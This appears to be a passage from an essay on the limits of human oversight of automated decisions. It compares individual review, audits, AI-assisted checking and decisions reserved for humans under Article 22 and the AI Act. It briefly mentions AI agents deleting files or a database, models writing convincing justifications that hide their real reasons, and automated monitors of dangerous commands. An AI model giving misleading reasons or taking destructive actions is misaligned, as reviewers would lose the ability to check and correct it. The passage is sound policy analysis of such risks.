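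Her disagreement is still valuable if it leads to a closer look, because somebody would then have to examine 108 cases instead of 1,000 and could correct 9 of the 10 errors. But there has to be a way to find out who is right. The bank can ask for a statement to check the missed payment in Anna's file, but there may be no equivalent for an engineering design that only another AI system fully understands.

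This also shows that the comparison with Article 22 holds up best where the affected person has information the system lacks. However capable a lender's software becomes, Anna will still know some things about her own life that are missing from its data. Freiesleben and colleagues consider such overlooked facts the strongest grounds for overturning a decision, because they can show that the decision was wrong, not just that the model was unreliable. Better models reduce the number of such cases, but her evidence remains just as relevant.

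A reviewer who cannot judge an answer may instead judge the reasons given for it, which is risky if those reasons do not reflect how the system reached the answer. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Mike cites, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start, because explanation techniques are incomplete even for conventional models. A language model can write a convincing justification for almost anything, so the Dutch data protection authority's objection to systems explaining their own decisions applies to AI agents too.

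Stated reasons can still help if the reviewer treats them as claims to check. If an agent writes that it deleted 300 files because they were duplicates, the reviewer can compare the files with the backup. This would show whether they were duplicates, but it would not rule out a hidden reason for deleting them. Similarly, a recruitment system may give a true and relevant reason for rejecting each woman, such as a gap in her CV, while not rejecting men for the same gap. Reviewers could detect this only by comparing many applicants.

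### Four ways to redesign oversight

**Strengthening individual review** is the proposal closest to Article 22. Its supporters can fairly say that the worst results come from reviewers who lacked time, information or authority. Anthropic's testers faced a stream of requests with nothing to mark the dangerous one, whereas a person who contests a decision points to a specific mistake and often brings evidence. Contested cases are also few enough that a reviewer can spend half an hour on each, and the affected person can enforce the right without waiting for a regulator to act. But the proposal does little for people who do not notice the decision, and it does not address cases such as an AI agent deleting a database.

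Ben Green and the Joint Research Centre's researchers put more weight on **institutional testing and audit**. An auditor can find patterns, such as discrimination or slight underpayment, that no single file reveals. Testing before deployment can also prevent irreversible harm. But audits measure average performance, so a model can pass every audit with 99% accuracy and still be wrong about a particular person. Audits by the operator are also easy to get wrong, as Foodinho's flawed expert report showed. An outside auditor needs access to the underlying data and needs to repeat the audit whenever the provider changes the model.

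A third approach is to **let AI systems assist the reviewer**. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers and did not tire. Reviewers will probably need some automated help when a system works faster than they can read or exceeds their understanding. But the assistant may miss the same errors as the system it checks, especially if the same company built both. Reviewers who grow used to the assistant may also stop checking for themselves.

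How much an assistant helps a reviewer depends largely on whether it shows its evidence. The Los Angeles court assistant quoted its evidence, so a reviewer could check it. An assistant that only returns "safe" or "unsafe" gives the reviewer one more output to defer to. An automated check may support the human reviewer but not replace them, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons and Article 22 requires human intervention.

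Finally, lawmakers could **reserve some decisions for humans**. CAIDP, a US-based policy group, told the Dutch data protection authority that an algorithm's role must be supportive and not "decisive or controlling". It also wants an obligation to shut systems down once humans can no longer control them. The Platform Work Directive already requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. One argument for such rules is that a person who makes a grave decision can be questioned about it. Another is that someone who makes five decisions a day can study each of them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the engineer with the parallel sessions reads each of Claude's reviews of a colleague's code before sending it.

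Software may in practice make a decision that is formally reserved for a human. If it assembles the file, recommends an answer and drafts the letter, the official is in the same position as the clerk who clicks approve. Reserving a decision therefore helps only if the official has other sources of information and few enough cases to have time to use them.

These proposals suit different parts of the same work. Suppose Anna's bank uses an agent to process loan applications. The agent would send data too quickly and too often for a clerk to watch, but an automated check could stop it from sending hers to the wrong place. A clerk could decide the applications near the threshold after reading the bank statements and before seeing the score. Outside auditors could plant errors in the clerk's queue and compare refusals across thousands of applicants. But none of them would be likely to discover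 that the missed payment belongs to someone else if all the bank's records attribute it to Anna. The bank still has to tell her about the payment and give her someone she can reply to.
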